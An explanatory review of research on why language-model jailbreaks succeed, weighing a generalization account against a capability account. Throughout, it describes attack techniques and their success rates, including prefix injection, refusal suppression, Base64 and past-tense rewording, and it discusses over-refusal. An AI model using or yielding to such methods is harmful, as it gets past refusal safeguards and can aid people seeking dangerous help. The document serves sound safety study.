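# Is jailbreak susceptibility a failure of generalization or a failure of capability?

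## What are the two explanations of why jailbreaks work?

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to answer a request that its developer trained it to refuse. A model may always refuse a request made in plain words but answer it when an attacker puts it in a rare language, in a code or as a scene in a story. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) applied eleven known techniques of this kind to eight models whose weights anyone can download. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% on the original requests to 18.65% on the altered ones.

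Researchers have two main explanations. The first is a generalization failure: the model can understand an altered request and tell that it is harmful, but the refusal it learned does not carry over to requests in that form. The second is a capability failure: the model answers because it cannot recognize the harm in the altered request. Developers would respond to the two differently. Bin Safi points out in *Recoverable but Unused* (2026) that if refusal depends on the script a request is written in, refusal training in more scripts should fix the problem, but the same training does nothing for a model that cannot read the script.

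### How a model learns to refuse

Developers build a language model in stages. In the first, pretraining, they adjust the model until it is good at predicting the next piece of text in a vast body of writing, much of it from the internet. This takes billions or trillions of examples and weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 experts. The resulting base model has learned languages, codes and literary styles that nobody set out to teach it, along with a good deal of the internet's bias and abuse. It can continue a text but does not yet reliably answer questions.

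Instruction tuning turns the base model into an assistant. Developers first train it on sample requests with good answers (supervised fine-tuning). People then compare several of its answers, and further training rewards the kind they prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Refusal training is the part that teaches the model to decline harmful requests, through either example answers or rewards. According to *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos et al., 2025), the preference data is meant to teach the model to follow instructions as well as it can, avoid false statements, and refuse instructions that could hurt someone. So the same training rewards the model for doing what users ask and sometimes for refusing.

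Refusal has also become less binary. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes moving from judging the user's intent to judging the model's output. The reward falls with the severity of any unsafe content in the answer and rises with how much the answer helps the user, directly or indirectly. A model trained this way may give a partial answer that nobody could act on, where an older model would have refused outright.

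### What an attack success rate measures

Researchers usually measure a jailbreak by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that it gets a model to answer. A human or automatic judge decides what counts as an answer, and the experimenter decides how many attempts the attack gets. Either choice can change the rate greatly.

Definitions of a successful jailbreak range from any response that is not a refusal to correct and sufficiently complete help, the strict standard of *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026). In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show that the choice of definition can greatly change the measured success rate. They translated 50 harmful requests into languages that are scarce in training data, including Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and gave them to three small open models. The attack's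 success rate was 96.0% when judged by searching the responses for stock refusal phrases, but 2.7% when judged by a language model that also rated how specific and convincing the responses were. When the researchers read the final responses from one of the models, Vicuna, they found that 31 of the 50 only translated the request back into English. In many cases, then, the model had misunderstood the task, even though the 96.0% score looks like a collapse of refusal training.

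Repeating an attack raises the chance of success, even if the attack itself does not improve. If each independent try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1%, ninety tries bring the chance to about 60%. This can work without disguising the request. Nguyen and colleagues put 50 unaltered requests to Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023, a hundred times each. The stricter judge scored half of the requests as answered, and an informal reading by hand gave about 42%.

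Published comparisons have had this problem. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine one in which a new attack had a success rate of 89% and an older one 31%. The new attack was scored on the best of 392 responses to each request, the older one on a single response. Experimenters can also lower the rate by requiring more successes. *The Great Pretender* (2026) raises the number required from one to ten, and the rate can drop sharply with no change in the attack.

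Judges also make mistakes, and their errors can differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected measured success rate as TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example, two models both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge misses more successes than it wrongly adds for the first model and does the reverse for the second.

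Even an accurate rate of unsafe responses is not enough to determine why a model gave or avoided them. In the MLCommons benchmark, three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues cannot tell whether those models were robust, failed to understand the altered prompts, or refused because the prompts looked like jailbreaks.

### The two accounts and what they predict

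Those who see jailbreaks as a generalization failure argue that refusal training covers too few kinds of request. Pretraining takes in a large part of what people have written, but refusal training uses a far smaller set of examples, and no developer could extend it to every form a request might take. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) called the result mismatched generalization, meaning that abilities from pretraining extend to inputs that refusal training does not reach. These inputs are out of distribution for refusal training, or unlike its examples. Supporters can cite successful jailbreaks as evidence. If a model gives a correct and relevant answer to a coded request, it must have decoded the request somehow. On this view, it failed to refuse because nothing in its training connected a request of that form with a refusal.

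A defender of the capability account can accept that the model decodes the request, because judging a request is a different task from answering it and may well be harder. To judge it, the model has to infer what the answer is for, who might get hurt, and whether the request's innocent framing is a pretext. A weaker model could understand each line of the request without working out its overall purpose. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) provides some evidence for this account, reporting that models with a better grasp of Nigerian Pidgin gave fewer harmful responses, with a correlation of −0.76.

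In Yoruba, which most of the same models understood much less well, the correlation was weak and slightly positive, because models that understood very little mostly failed to engage with the requests. *SpeechJBB* (2026), a test of models that take spoken input, likewise finds that a model deflects when it cannot make out the request. The capability explanation therefore applies only to models that understand a request well enough to answer it but not well enough to recognize the harm.

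Because of that middle condition, the capability account predicts that a given disguise should start to work as a model's reading improves, then stop working once the model can recognize the request behind it. The most capable models should therefore be the hardest to fool. The generalization account gives no reason to expect this decline. A more capable model can follow instructions in more codes, languages and roundabout phrasings, and more of these fall outside its refusal training unless developers extend that training at the same pace. The MLCommons figures somewhat support the capability account, since the three smallest models lost about 21 percentage points of safety under attack and the larger ones lost much less. However, Maple and colleagues call this tentative, and the larger models may simply have had more or better refusal training.

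Adding training data should distinguish the two explanations more clearly. If the problem is that safety training didn't cover the attacked form, examples of refusals in that form should quickly stop attacks that use it, and a varied enough set should give some protection against forms it doesn't contain. If the problem is that the model reads that form poorly, the same examples teach it little about harm. At best, it learns to refuse everything in that format, including harmless requests (over-refusal). Ordinary text in that language or code, without any refusals, should help more.

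Improvement from reasoning before answering is weaker evidence, because both accounts can explain it. A model that works through a coded request step by step may notice a harm it had missed. Or it may write out a plain version of the request, which then resembles the examples in its refusal training. The accounts make different predictions only for requests whose harm the model could already recognize without the extra steps, where the capability account predicts no improvement.

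Wei and colleagues also proposed a further explanation, competing objectives, which fits neither account. A model's tendency to follow instructions and continue a text can outweigh its tendency to refuse. In these cases the model may detect the harm, and the request may be in the kind of plain English that refusal training covers. Peláez-González and colleagues place the conflict where an answer would be both helpful and harmful, so that training has to strike a trade-off. If they are right, size alone should not help, because a larger model with the same mixture of objectives would have the same conflict. More refusal examples would shift the balance toward refusal but also increase over-refusal.

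### Measuring recognition apart from refusal

To choose between the accounts, an experimenter has to measure recognition separately from how the model responds. Recognition here means the model's ability to work out what a request asks and to judge it harmful. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tests models on the same task with benign, ambiguous and malicious intent. It finds that in some failures the model misses that a request calls for limits, and in others it doesn't keep to those limits while answering. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) makes the same distinction for attacks that give the model a character to play.

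Crossing recognition with refusal gives four cells.

| | The model refuses | The model does not refuse |
|---|---|---|
| It recognizes the harm | Genuine refusal | Informed compliance: a generalization failure or competing objectives |
| It does not recognize the harm | Blind refusal, for instance of anything in an odd format | Deflection if it produces something off the point; a capability failure if it answers the request |

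Deflection can be mistaken for safety. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term "safety-by-failure" for a model that appears safe in some language only because it did not understand the request. The table can isolate capability failures, but it cannot separate competing objectives from generalization failures because both fall in the same cell. To tell them apart, an experimenter needs to know whether the input resembled the refusal training data.

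The attack success rate then splits into two parts:

ASR = P(recognized) × P(complies given recognized) + P(not recognized) × P(complies given not recognized)

This is arithmetic, and it holds whichever account is right. The dispute is over which part is larger.

In an invented example of this split, an attacker sends a model 1,000 disguised requests. The model recognizes the harm in 800 of them and answers 240 of those (30%). It doesn't recognize the harm in the other 200 and answers 120 of those (60%). In total, it answers 360 requests, or 36%. If developers gave the model perfect recognition and changed nothing else, it would still answer 30% of the requests. If they instead got it to refuse every request whose harm it recognizes, without changing its recognition, it would answer 12%.

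In these figures, the model answers unrecognized requests at twice the rate of recognized ones, so recognition looks strongly protective, but two thirds of the successful attacks involve requests the model did recognize. Comprehension can therefore correlate with safety, as it does for Nigerian Pidgin, even when poor comprehension accounts for the smaller share of the jailbreaks. The choice of judge also affects that share. If 60 of the 120 answers to unrecognized requests were off-topic replies that a lax judge counted as successes, the true success rate for those requests is 30%, and the capability share of the successes drops from a third to a fifth.

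The calculation for perfect recognition assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the model would treat the 200 newly recognized requests like the other 800. A disguise affects which requests a model understands, so the two groups may also differ in other ways, such as length or subtlety. For this reason, *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) uses a comparison limited to the understood requests as a check, never as the main result.

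### Cases that the test handles badly

Experimenters usually test whether a model can recognize the harm in a request by asking it, in a separate exchange, what the request means or whether it is dangerous. That question directs the model to the meaning, which it may not have considered while answering the original request. Bin Safi finds that models can often recover, when asked, a meaning that they do not otherwise act on. Under the definitions used here, such a case is a generalization failure if the model also answers the original request, because the ability is present. Someone who thinks an ability counts only when it operates unprompted would call it a capability failure, even if they accepted all the same measurements.

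Other requests contain no detectable sign of their purpose. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) builds a benchmark from harmful tasks that can be split into subtasks, each harmless in isolation, so a model that sees only one subtask has nothing to recognize. Many dual-use questions are similar, since a student and a criminal might ask them in the same words. A model that answers has not failed to generalize, and a more capable model given only the same words would do no better. Experiments should exclude these requests, because including them would inflate the "not recognized" row and make the capability account look stronger than it is. OpenAI moved to judging outputs partly because refusal training had handled dual-use requests poorly, and the content of an answer can be inspected even when the user's purpose can't.

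### Pfau's division

Jacob Pfau, in *A frame for thinking about adversarial attacks vs jailbreaks*, instead sorts attacks by what they exploit. Cognition attacks exploit the model's internal circuits, which are useful in general but which an unusual input can recombine in pathological ways. His examples include character strings optimized by an algorithm against the model, and steering attacks, which interfere with its internal activations. Generalization attacks exploit the fact that training never specifies how the model should behave in every situation. Pfau's example is a user who asks for help building a bomb and says that someone will kill them if they do not get it. He argues that training on ordinary questions and answers will usually not determine what the model should do in such a case.

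He expects more ordinary training data and more exploration during training to steadily improve resistance to generalization attacks, but he is unsure how they would affect cognition attacks. He expects rewording or filtering the input to stop many cognition attacks, but not to help with the man at gunpoint, because any paraphrase would still tell the same story.

Pfau's cognition attacks differ from capability failures. He says that capable models, and humans too, have the exploitable circuits, so an attack of this type need not depend on a lack of understanding. His division conflicts with the others over encoded prompts. He lists requests in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols, among the cognition attacks, while Wei and colleagues use the same encoding as a leading example of mismatched generalization. Decoding the request before the model answers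 would not settle which classification is right, because success would fit both explanations. Decoding is a form of rewording, which Pfau expects to work against cognition attacks, but it also turns the request back into the kind of text that refusal training covers. Changing the training data would be a more useful test. If developers added some encoded requests, with refusals where appropriate, and the attack success rate fell steadily as they added more, encoded prompts would count as generalization attacks by Pfau's own criterion.

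## Why might refusal training cover less than the model understands?

According to Wei and colleagues, mismatched generalization occurs because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than refusal training does. A model may therefore understand a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse it.

The difference in size does not fully explain this, because models also learn to follow instructions from a small dataset. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models using about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 for the reward model (which learns to score answers as people would) and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. More than 96% of the data was in English. If a model with training like this can follow encoded instructions, its instruction following has spread well beyond its examples.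 The argument needs a reason why refusal did not spread as far.

One possible reason is that pretraining already favors answering, since an answer is usually a more natural continuation of a request than a refusal is. InstructGPT's developers also prioritized helpfulness during training when it conflicted with avoiding harm, although they asked evaluators to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness. Wei and colleagues' other hypothesis, competing objectives, concerns this tendency to answer.

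### Competing objectives

Wei and colleagues built two families of attack on the idea that a prompt can make safety conflict with following instructions and continuing a text. In prefix injection, the attacker tells the model how to begin its reply. The model follows the instruction because it looks harmless, and in pretraining text a refusal rarely follows such an opening. In refusal suppression, the attacker tells the model not to use the usual wording of a refusal. This makes the model more likely to start answering, and once it has started, a sudden reversal would be an unlikely continuation.

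Reinforcement learning preserves some of this pull, because developers add a penalty that keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself. OpenAI trained InstructGPT to maximize

E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))] + γ E[log π(z)]

Here r(x, y) is the reward for giving answer y to prompt x, π is the model in training, and π_ref is a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning began. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the copy's, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. The last term rewards the model for still predicting pretraining text z well. Wei and colleagues describe the penalty as a distance from the base model. In InstructGPT it was the distance from the supervised fine-tuned model, already trained on human demonstrations, so only the last term ties the model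 directly to pretraining.

Without that last term, the optimal π(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β). Any answer the earlier copy could give keeps some probability, however low its reward. If refusing earns Δ more reward than answering, the trained model's odds of answering rather than refusing are the earlier copy's odds multiplied by exp(−Δ/β).

As an invented example, suppose the copy would answer a harmful request four times for every refusal, and Δ is six times β. The trained model's odds of answering are then 4 × e^−6, or about 0.01, so it answers around 1% of the time. If an attacker rewords the request so that the copy would answer 999 times for every refusal, and Δ and β stay the same, the odds rise to about 2.5 and the model answers 71% of the time. Mismatched generalization would instead change the factor that depends on Δ. If the model had learned no preference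 for refusal on requests in some code, Δ would in effect be zero, and the model would answer 80% of the time, like the copy. The formula strictly describes only prompts that the model trains on, so the 71% assumes that the learned preference carries over in full to the reworded request.

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, tested how much the penalty matters by taking a training method with the same kind of penalty and changing only the reference for harmful prompts. The frozen copy saw each of these prompts with an added line asking for an ethical response, so the penalty now kept the model close to safer answers. Across eleven ways of putting the requests, the average attack success rate fell from 42.0% to 36.95% on one benchmark and from 28.4% to 20.9% on another. Adding the line to harmless prompts as well made the model less safe, which suggests that the gain came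 from the changed reference for harmful ones. The penalty therefore seems to contribute to jailbreaks, but most of the successful attacks remained after this change.

Refusal training also seems to act mainly on the start of a response. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared how trained models and their base versions predict each token (a word or piece of a word) in harmful answers to harmful requests. The predictions differed much more over the first few tokens than later, as measured by KL divergence. The base version of Llama 2 gave harmful responses to 68.6% of requests, but only 2.1% when the researchers started its reply with a short apology and refusal. When they instead started the trained models' replies with part of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful responses rose from near zero to over 50% as that part grew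 longer.

Qi and colleagues trace this to how refusal training works. Human demonstrators do not naturally write responses that start with harmful help and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never starts a harmful answer, so it is rarely penalized for continuing one. On this account, prefix injection also exploits a gap in coverage, because even when the request is in plain English, a partly written harmful answer is out of distribution for refusal training. The two hypotheses overlap here, since the model's tendency to continue the text overrides refusal in a situation that the training did not include.

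Developers can make safety training affect more of the response. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow, but finds that its effect extends further through the response when a model learns to assess the user's intent before deciding how to respond. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, finds that they differ greatly from the base model throughout responses to safety prompts, but only a little on general prompts.

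### The 2023 experiment

In April and May 2023, Wei and colleagues tried 30 methods on Anthropic's Claude v1.3 and two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and the more capable GPT-4. The methods included a control that left the request unchanged and several ablations, which removed or altered one supposedly important ingredient of a method. The main set of 32 harmful prompts came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing, so the developers had probably trained against similar requests. The researchers also generated 317 prompts with GPT-4 and didn't look at them until they had collected the data. They removed any prompt that GPT-4 or Claude answered without an attack, and tested only the three most successful methods on this second set.

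The researchers labelled each response by hand as a refusal, a harmful answer on the topic of the original request, or unclear. Misunderstandings and off-topic replies were labelled unclear, so they did not count as successes. The labels did not measure whether a harmful answer was correct or useful. The researchers also tested each method on one harmless question to check that the model could still work under it.

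| Share of the 32 prompts answered | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request unchanged | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| Prefix injection | 28% | 22% | 0% |
| The same, with a neutral greeting as the opening | 3% | 6% | 0% |
| Refusal suppression | 28% | 25% | 16% |
| The same, with the rules reversed | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Base64 request and reply | 3% | 34% | 38% |
| Base64, prefix injection and refusal suppression together | 0% | 56% | 66% |
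| The above with rules on style and format | 3% | 94% | 81% |
| At least one method | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The ablations are good evidence for competing objectives in the two OpenAI models. Prefix injection loses most of its effect when the required opening is a neutral greeting, which still makes the prompt longer and dictates how the reply begins but does not commit the model to answering. Refusal suppression loses its effect entirely when its rules are reversed. Prefix injection alone did nothing on Claude, so only refusal suppression supports the hypothesis for that model.

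The 100% in the last row is the success rate for an attacker who can try every method on every prompt. On the larger set of 317 prompts, at least one of the top three methods succeeded on 96% of prompts with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude. The most successful single method worked on 93% with GPT-4 and 89% with Claude, close to the rates on the smaller set, so the researchers had not simply fitted their attacks to those 32 prompts.

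Claude's results also show how narrowly training against an attack can work. Claude refused every harmful request presented through role-play prompts from a popular jailbreak-sharing site, except for 9% under one version of the prompt. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role-play. But under some of these prompts, Claude also refused a harmless question. It had apparently learned in part to refuse the format, and it remained vulnerable to other kinds of attack.

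### What the Base64 comparison shows

The clearest evidence for mismatched generalization comes from requests encoded in Base64. When GPT-3.5 Turbo received encoded requests and instructions to reply in Base64, 91% of the outcomes were unclear, and it also failed a harmless test question. It gave few harmful answers because it could not read the requests. GPT-4 passed the harmless question and produced no unclear outcomes. It answered 34% of the encoded requests and refused 66%, while it refused 94% of requests in plain English.

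GPT-4 had learned to read and write Base64 without learning to refuse in it as reliably. Weaker safety training overall is unlikely to explain this, since OpenAI reported that GPT-4 responded to disallowed requests 82% less often than GPT-3.5. Wei and colleagues suggest that large models learn Base64 during pretraining, but that refusal training probably contains nothing similar, which makes the input "far out-of-distribution".

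Still, GPT-4 refused about two thirds of the encoded requests, so its refusals generalized to some extent. They generalized much better when the reply could be in plain text. With only the request encoded, GPT-4 answered 9% of requests and Claude answered none. With only the reply encoded, the rates were 6% and 3%. Encoding both had a much larger effect than encoding either one alone. In one of GPT-4's published refusals, the model first decoded the request into plain English and then declined it. An encoded reply removes that step and also puts the model's usual opening words of refusal into an unfamiliar form.

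Part of the attack's strength may therefore come from the dependence on a reply's opening words that Qi and colleagues later found. That would still be a generalization failure, but it would involve the form of the reply as much as the form of the request. The numbers are also small, since 34% is eleven prompts and 9% is three.

The comparison is weaker evidence against a capability failure. An on-topic answer shows that GPT-4 decoded the request, but the researchers did not separately test whether it could recognize the same encoded request as harmful. Its 66% refusal rate suggests that it often could. For the prompts it answered, a defender of the capability account could argue that decoding took up capacity the model would otherwise have used to judge the request.

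### Why a larger model might not be safer

Wei and colleagues conclude that scale alone will not stop jailbreaks, because a larger model keeps the same conflict between objectives and gains more abilities that refusal training has to cover. Attackers can combine those abilities, so the number of forms a harmful request can take may grow faster than developers can add training examples.

Their results are more mixed than this suggests. One role-play attack succeeded on 97% of prompts with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% with GPT-4, so the more capable model resisted it better. They acknowledge that scale changes where the weak points are. Their argument depends only on the narrower claim that some weaknesses appear because a model has become more capable.

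They named ROT13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one thirteen places along, as a likely future case. GPT-4 gave unclear responses to 62% of ROT13 requests, but they thought its successor might read the cipher reliably. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) gives an example in which a later model, o1, does decode a harmful ROT13 request in its reasoning, but also notices the attempt to get around its rules and refuses. OpenAI had taught o1 the text of its safety rules and trained it to reason about them, so scale alone doesn't explain the refusal.

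Wei and colleagues propose safety-capability parity, meaning that safeguards should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A filter that cannot decode Base64 will pass an encoded request to a model that can, and will also miss harm in the encoded reply. Human labellers have a similar problem with text they cannot read. An attacker can also use a capable model to find weak points. In one of the paper's attacks, GPT-4 picked out the sensitive words in a request for the researchers to disguise. The attack worked on 34% of prompts against GPT-4 and 59% against Claude, but 9% against GPT-3.5 Turbo.

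This kind of parity is necessary, but the argument does not show that it is sufficient. A filter with the same skills as the model could also understand harmful content that it has not learned to flag. Wei and colleagues suggest removing the conflict between objectives by building in human values from pretraining onward. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) attempts something similar. Before instruction tuning, it trains the base model on worked reasoning about both harmful and ordinary requests, in a shared structure, so that the model learns to judge harm as part of its general reasoning.

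The effects of early training do not necessarily last, however. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a stage between pretraining and later training that adds documents meant to encourage either aligned or misaligned behavior. Both kinds of document improved alignment by similar amounts on chat tests, but neither made a difference on tests in which the model acted as an agent. Additional reinforcement learning mattered more across the tests. The tests measured general conduct, so they are only indirect evidence about jailbreaks.

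### Could the researchers know what the training had covered?

Wei and colleagues presumed that OpenAI's and Anthropic's refusal data contained no Base64, but they could not check because neither company had published the data. They describe their confirmation as indirect and call for replications on open models.

In *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests, using two datasets of different sizes. The smaller had 800 harmful requests with refusals and 2,500 ordinary requests with helpful answers. The larger had 5,000 and 30,000. Even with the smaller one, the model refused plain harmful requests well. But it did poorly on four kinds of attack that the data did not contain, including a cipher and requests in the past tense. This supports the view that refusal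 training can succeed on familiar requests and still fail to carry over to unfamiliar ones.

Wang and colleagues then tested whether those attacks were beyond the model's ability by sampling up to 128 responses to each attack and scoring the model on the best one. With 128 responses, the attack success rate fell by an average of 60%, and it dropped below 10% for the cipher and for a set of jailbreaks from the internet. They conclude that the model has enough knowledge about safety but does not use it consistently.

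The sampling test does not fully support that conclusion. A model that refused at random 3% of the time would produce at least one refusal in 128 tries about 98% of the time, even if it understood nothing about the request. The test shows that the model can still refuse under attack. To show that it recognizes the harm, researchers would also need to find that it refuses disguised harmful requests more often than harmless ones in the same disguise.

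The larger dataset, which had more examples of refusing plain requests, also improved results on the unfamiliar attacks, especially those using the past tense or persuasion. Coverage therefore seems to be a matter of degree, since refusal training can give some protection against forms of attack it doesn't include.

### Attacks that combine both mechanisms

The strongest methods in the 2023 experiment exploit both mechanisms, so their results do not show which hypothesis matters more. If Base64, prefix injection and refusal suppression had succeeded independently of one another, at least one would have worked on about 60% of prompts with GPT-4 and just under 50% with Claude. Combining all three in a single prompt worked on 56% with GPT-4 and 66% with Claude. With GPT-4, the combination did no better than trying the methods separately might have done. It apparently did better with Claude,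 which suggests that one mechanism made the other more effective.

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) still sorts attacks by the two hypotheses. Peláez-González and colleagues found two types insufficient and added "mixed attacks" and a category for lack of robustness. Lack of robustness covers kinds of harmful request that appear in the training data, but with too few examples to make refusal reliable. In practice, this is hard to distinguish from mismatched generalization, because both result from thin coverage and outsiders cannot count the training examples.

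### When does an input count as out of distribution?

If the only sign that an input lies outside refusal training is that the model answers it, mismatched generalization can explain any successful jailbreak, but only after the fact. Wei and colleagues partly avoid this circularity by using the hypothesis to design new attacks before testing them. But some of the disguises it suggests did not work well. GPT-4 refused 84% of requests in which symbols replaced similar-looking letters and 81% of those without vowels, although it could read both. OpenAI may have trained it on such text, or refusal may carry over easily to text that still looks somewhat like English. Without a measure of distance from the training data, either explanation can be used to defend the hypothesis against these results.

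Researchers can avoid the problem by deciding what counts as unfamiliar before they train the model. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) randomly split tasks into training and test sets. Models imitated a safe teacher and an unsafe one about equally well on the training tasks, but what they learned from the safe teacher carried over less well to new tasks. The experiments involved simulated drones and customer-service agents, not jailbreaks, but they support the claim Wei and colleagues rely on, that safe behavior generalizes less well than competence even when both fit the training data.

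*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) defines a jailbreak without reference to the training data. It treats a jailbreak as a failure of invariance, in which changing the form of a prompt changes the response even though the harmful intent stays the same. Anyone can check for this by comparing the model's responses, but the check does not distinguish a failure of generalization from a failure of capability, because a model that doesn't recognize the harm in the new form would also fail.

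Other experiments suggest that safety training need not be narrow. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), models that had learned to stay within their authorization still did so when the researchers changed the wording, the scenario or how permission was divided between accounts. OpenAI added a small share of training on traits such as truthfulness to its usual reinforcement learning, and the model improved on 44 of 53 independent benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of beneficial trait training make AI models*. By contrast, *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that safety training on some kinds of unfinished prompt left models more vulnerable to most of the other kinds. How broadly safety training generalizes seems to depend on what it teaches and how, so a gap between refusal and understanding is likely but not inevitable.

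### A 2026 study of combined attacks

Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, present their results as empirical support for mismatched generalization. They tested gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, on 70 harmful prompts in seven categories. One familiar jailbreak technique succeeded on 14.3% of the prompts, and a combination of three succeeded on 71.4%. They suggest that the model had learned to handle such techniques individually but not together, and that developers cannot cover every combination because the number of combinations grows exponentially.

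The study extends the 2023 finding about combinations to a newer model that OpenAI had trained to reason about safety before answering, but it does little to answer the objections. OpenAI published the model's weights but not its refusal data, so Shida and colleagues also had to infer what the training covered. Their combination includes appeals to helpfulness, which they classify under competing objectives. They also had no measure of how unfamiliar the combined prompts were that did not depend on the attack's success. One pair of techniques did as well as all three, so adding a technique did not always raise the success rate.

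Shida and colleagues argue that the combined demands overload the model and leave too little of its reasoning for judging safety. This may even favor the capability explanation, because a model that misses the harm due to overload has a capability failure under the definitions used here, at least for that prompt. They did not measure whether the model recognizes harm under this load. An experimenter could test this by also asking, in the same prompt, whether the request is harmful. If the model usually answered incorrectly, overload would be the better explanation. If it classified the request as harmful and still complied, the failure would lie in its refusal training or its competing objectives.

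## Does refusal depend on the wording of a request rather than its meaning?

Translating or encoding a request changes how easily a model can read it, so a failure to refuse could come from poor understanding. Researchers can largely avoid this problem by keeping the request in plain English and changing its wording or format without changing its meaning. If a model that reads English well refuses one version and answers the other, poor understanding is an unlikely explanation.

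### The past-tense study

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, ran a simple version of this test. They took 100 harmful requests in ten categories from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite each one as a question about how people did the same thing in the past. They tried each request 20 times, with a new rewrite each time, and counted the attack as successful if any of the 20 responses was unsafe. GPT-4, Llama 3 70B and a simple program that looks for stock refusal phrases each judged the responses. The table gives attack success rates for five of the ten models tested.

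| Model | Direct request (GPT-4 judge) | Past tense (GPT-4 judge) | Past tense (Llama 3 judge) | Future tense (GPT-4 judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 9% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 25% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 47% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 65% | 61% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 50% | 56% |

The two language-model judges' scores differ by up to 28 percentage points here, but both sets of scores show a large increase for most models. GPT-4o's score from the phrase-matching program was 73%, up from 13% for direct requests.

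Allowing twenty attempts per request also inflates the success rates, although GPT-4o answered 57% of the requests on a single attempt. If every attempt at every request had a 57% chance of success, practically all the requests would have succeeded within 20 attempts. Twelve requests never succeeded, so the rewording must work much better on some requests than on others. For most models it worked on nearly all requests about hacking, fraud and economic harm, but less often on harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that requests in the last three categories contain more telltale words, and that these words alone are often sufficient to trigger a refusal in any tense.

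Protection against other attacks did not extend to requests in the past tense. Putting requests in the past tense raised the attack success rate from 23% to 98% on R2D2, which its developers had trained to resist strings optimized by an algorithm. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tried such strings on GPT-4o, after optimizing them on a different model. Their success rate was only 1% by the Llama 3 judge, compared with 65% for the past tense.

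They then tested whether a model could learn from examples to refuse past-tense requests. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense rewrites of half the requests, each with a one-line refusal, and tested it on the other half. They also varied the amount of ordinary conversation in the training data and measured over-refusal on 100 harmless requests about similar topics.

| Refusals in the fine-tuning data | Past-tense attack success (GPT-4 judge) | Over-refusal |
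|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

A few hundred one-line refusals are unlikely to have taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to read the past tense or to understand what makes a request dangerous, so the quick repair fits a generalization failure. The repair also worked on requests that were not in the fine-tuning data, but over-refusal had risen from 3% to 22% by the point where the attack stopped working. The 2% mixture was a better compromise, with less over-refusal than Llama 3 8B (6% against 19%) and a slightly lower attack success rate.

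The experiment lacks an important control because the harmless requests in the benchmark are commands, not questions about the past. The model may have learned to detect harm in past-tense questions, or it may have become more likely to refuse any past-tense question on a sensitive subject. Only a test with harmless historical questions could distinguish the two.

### A missed form or a judgment about history?

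Andriushchenko and Flammarion think past-tense requests get past refusals mainly because they are out of distribution for refusal training. But a question about the past differs slightly from a command to do something now. Historians and curious readers ask how people once committed crimes or made weapons, and a model should answer many of their questions. The model may detect the dangerous subject and still classify the historical question as less harmful.

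This reading makes the case harder to classify. A model that really judged the historical question harmless would have failed to recognize the harm, which counts as a capability failure under the definitions used here. But the error would come from giving too much weight to how the user framed the question and too little to what the answer would contain, not from a lack of knowledge or reading skill.

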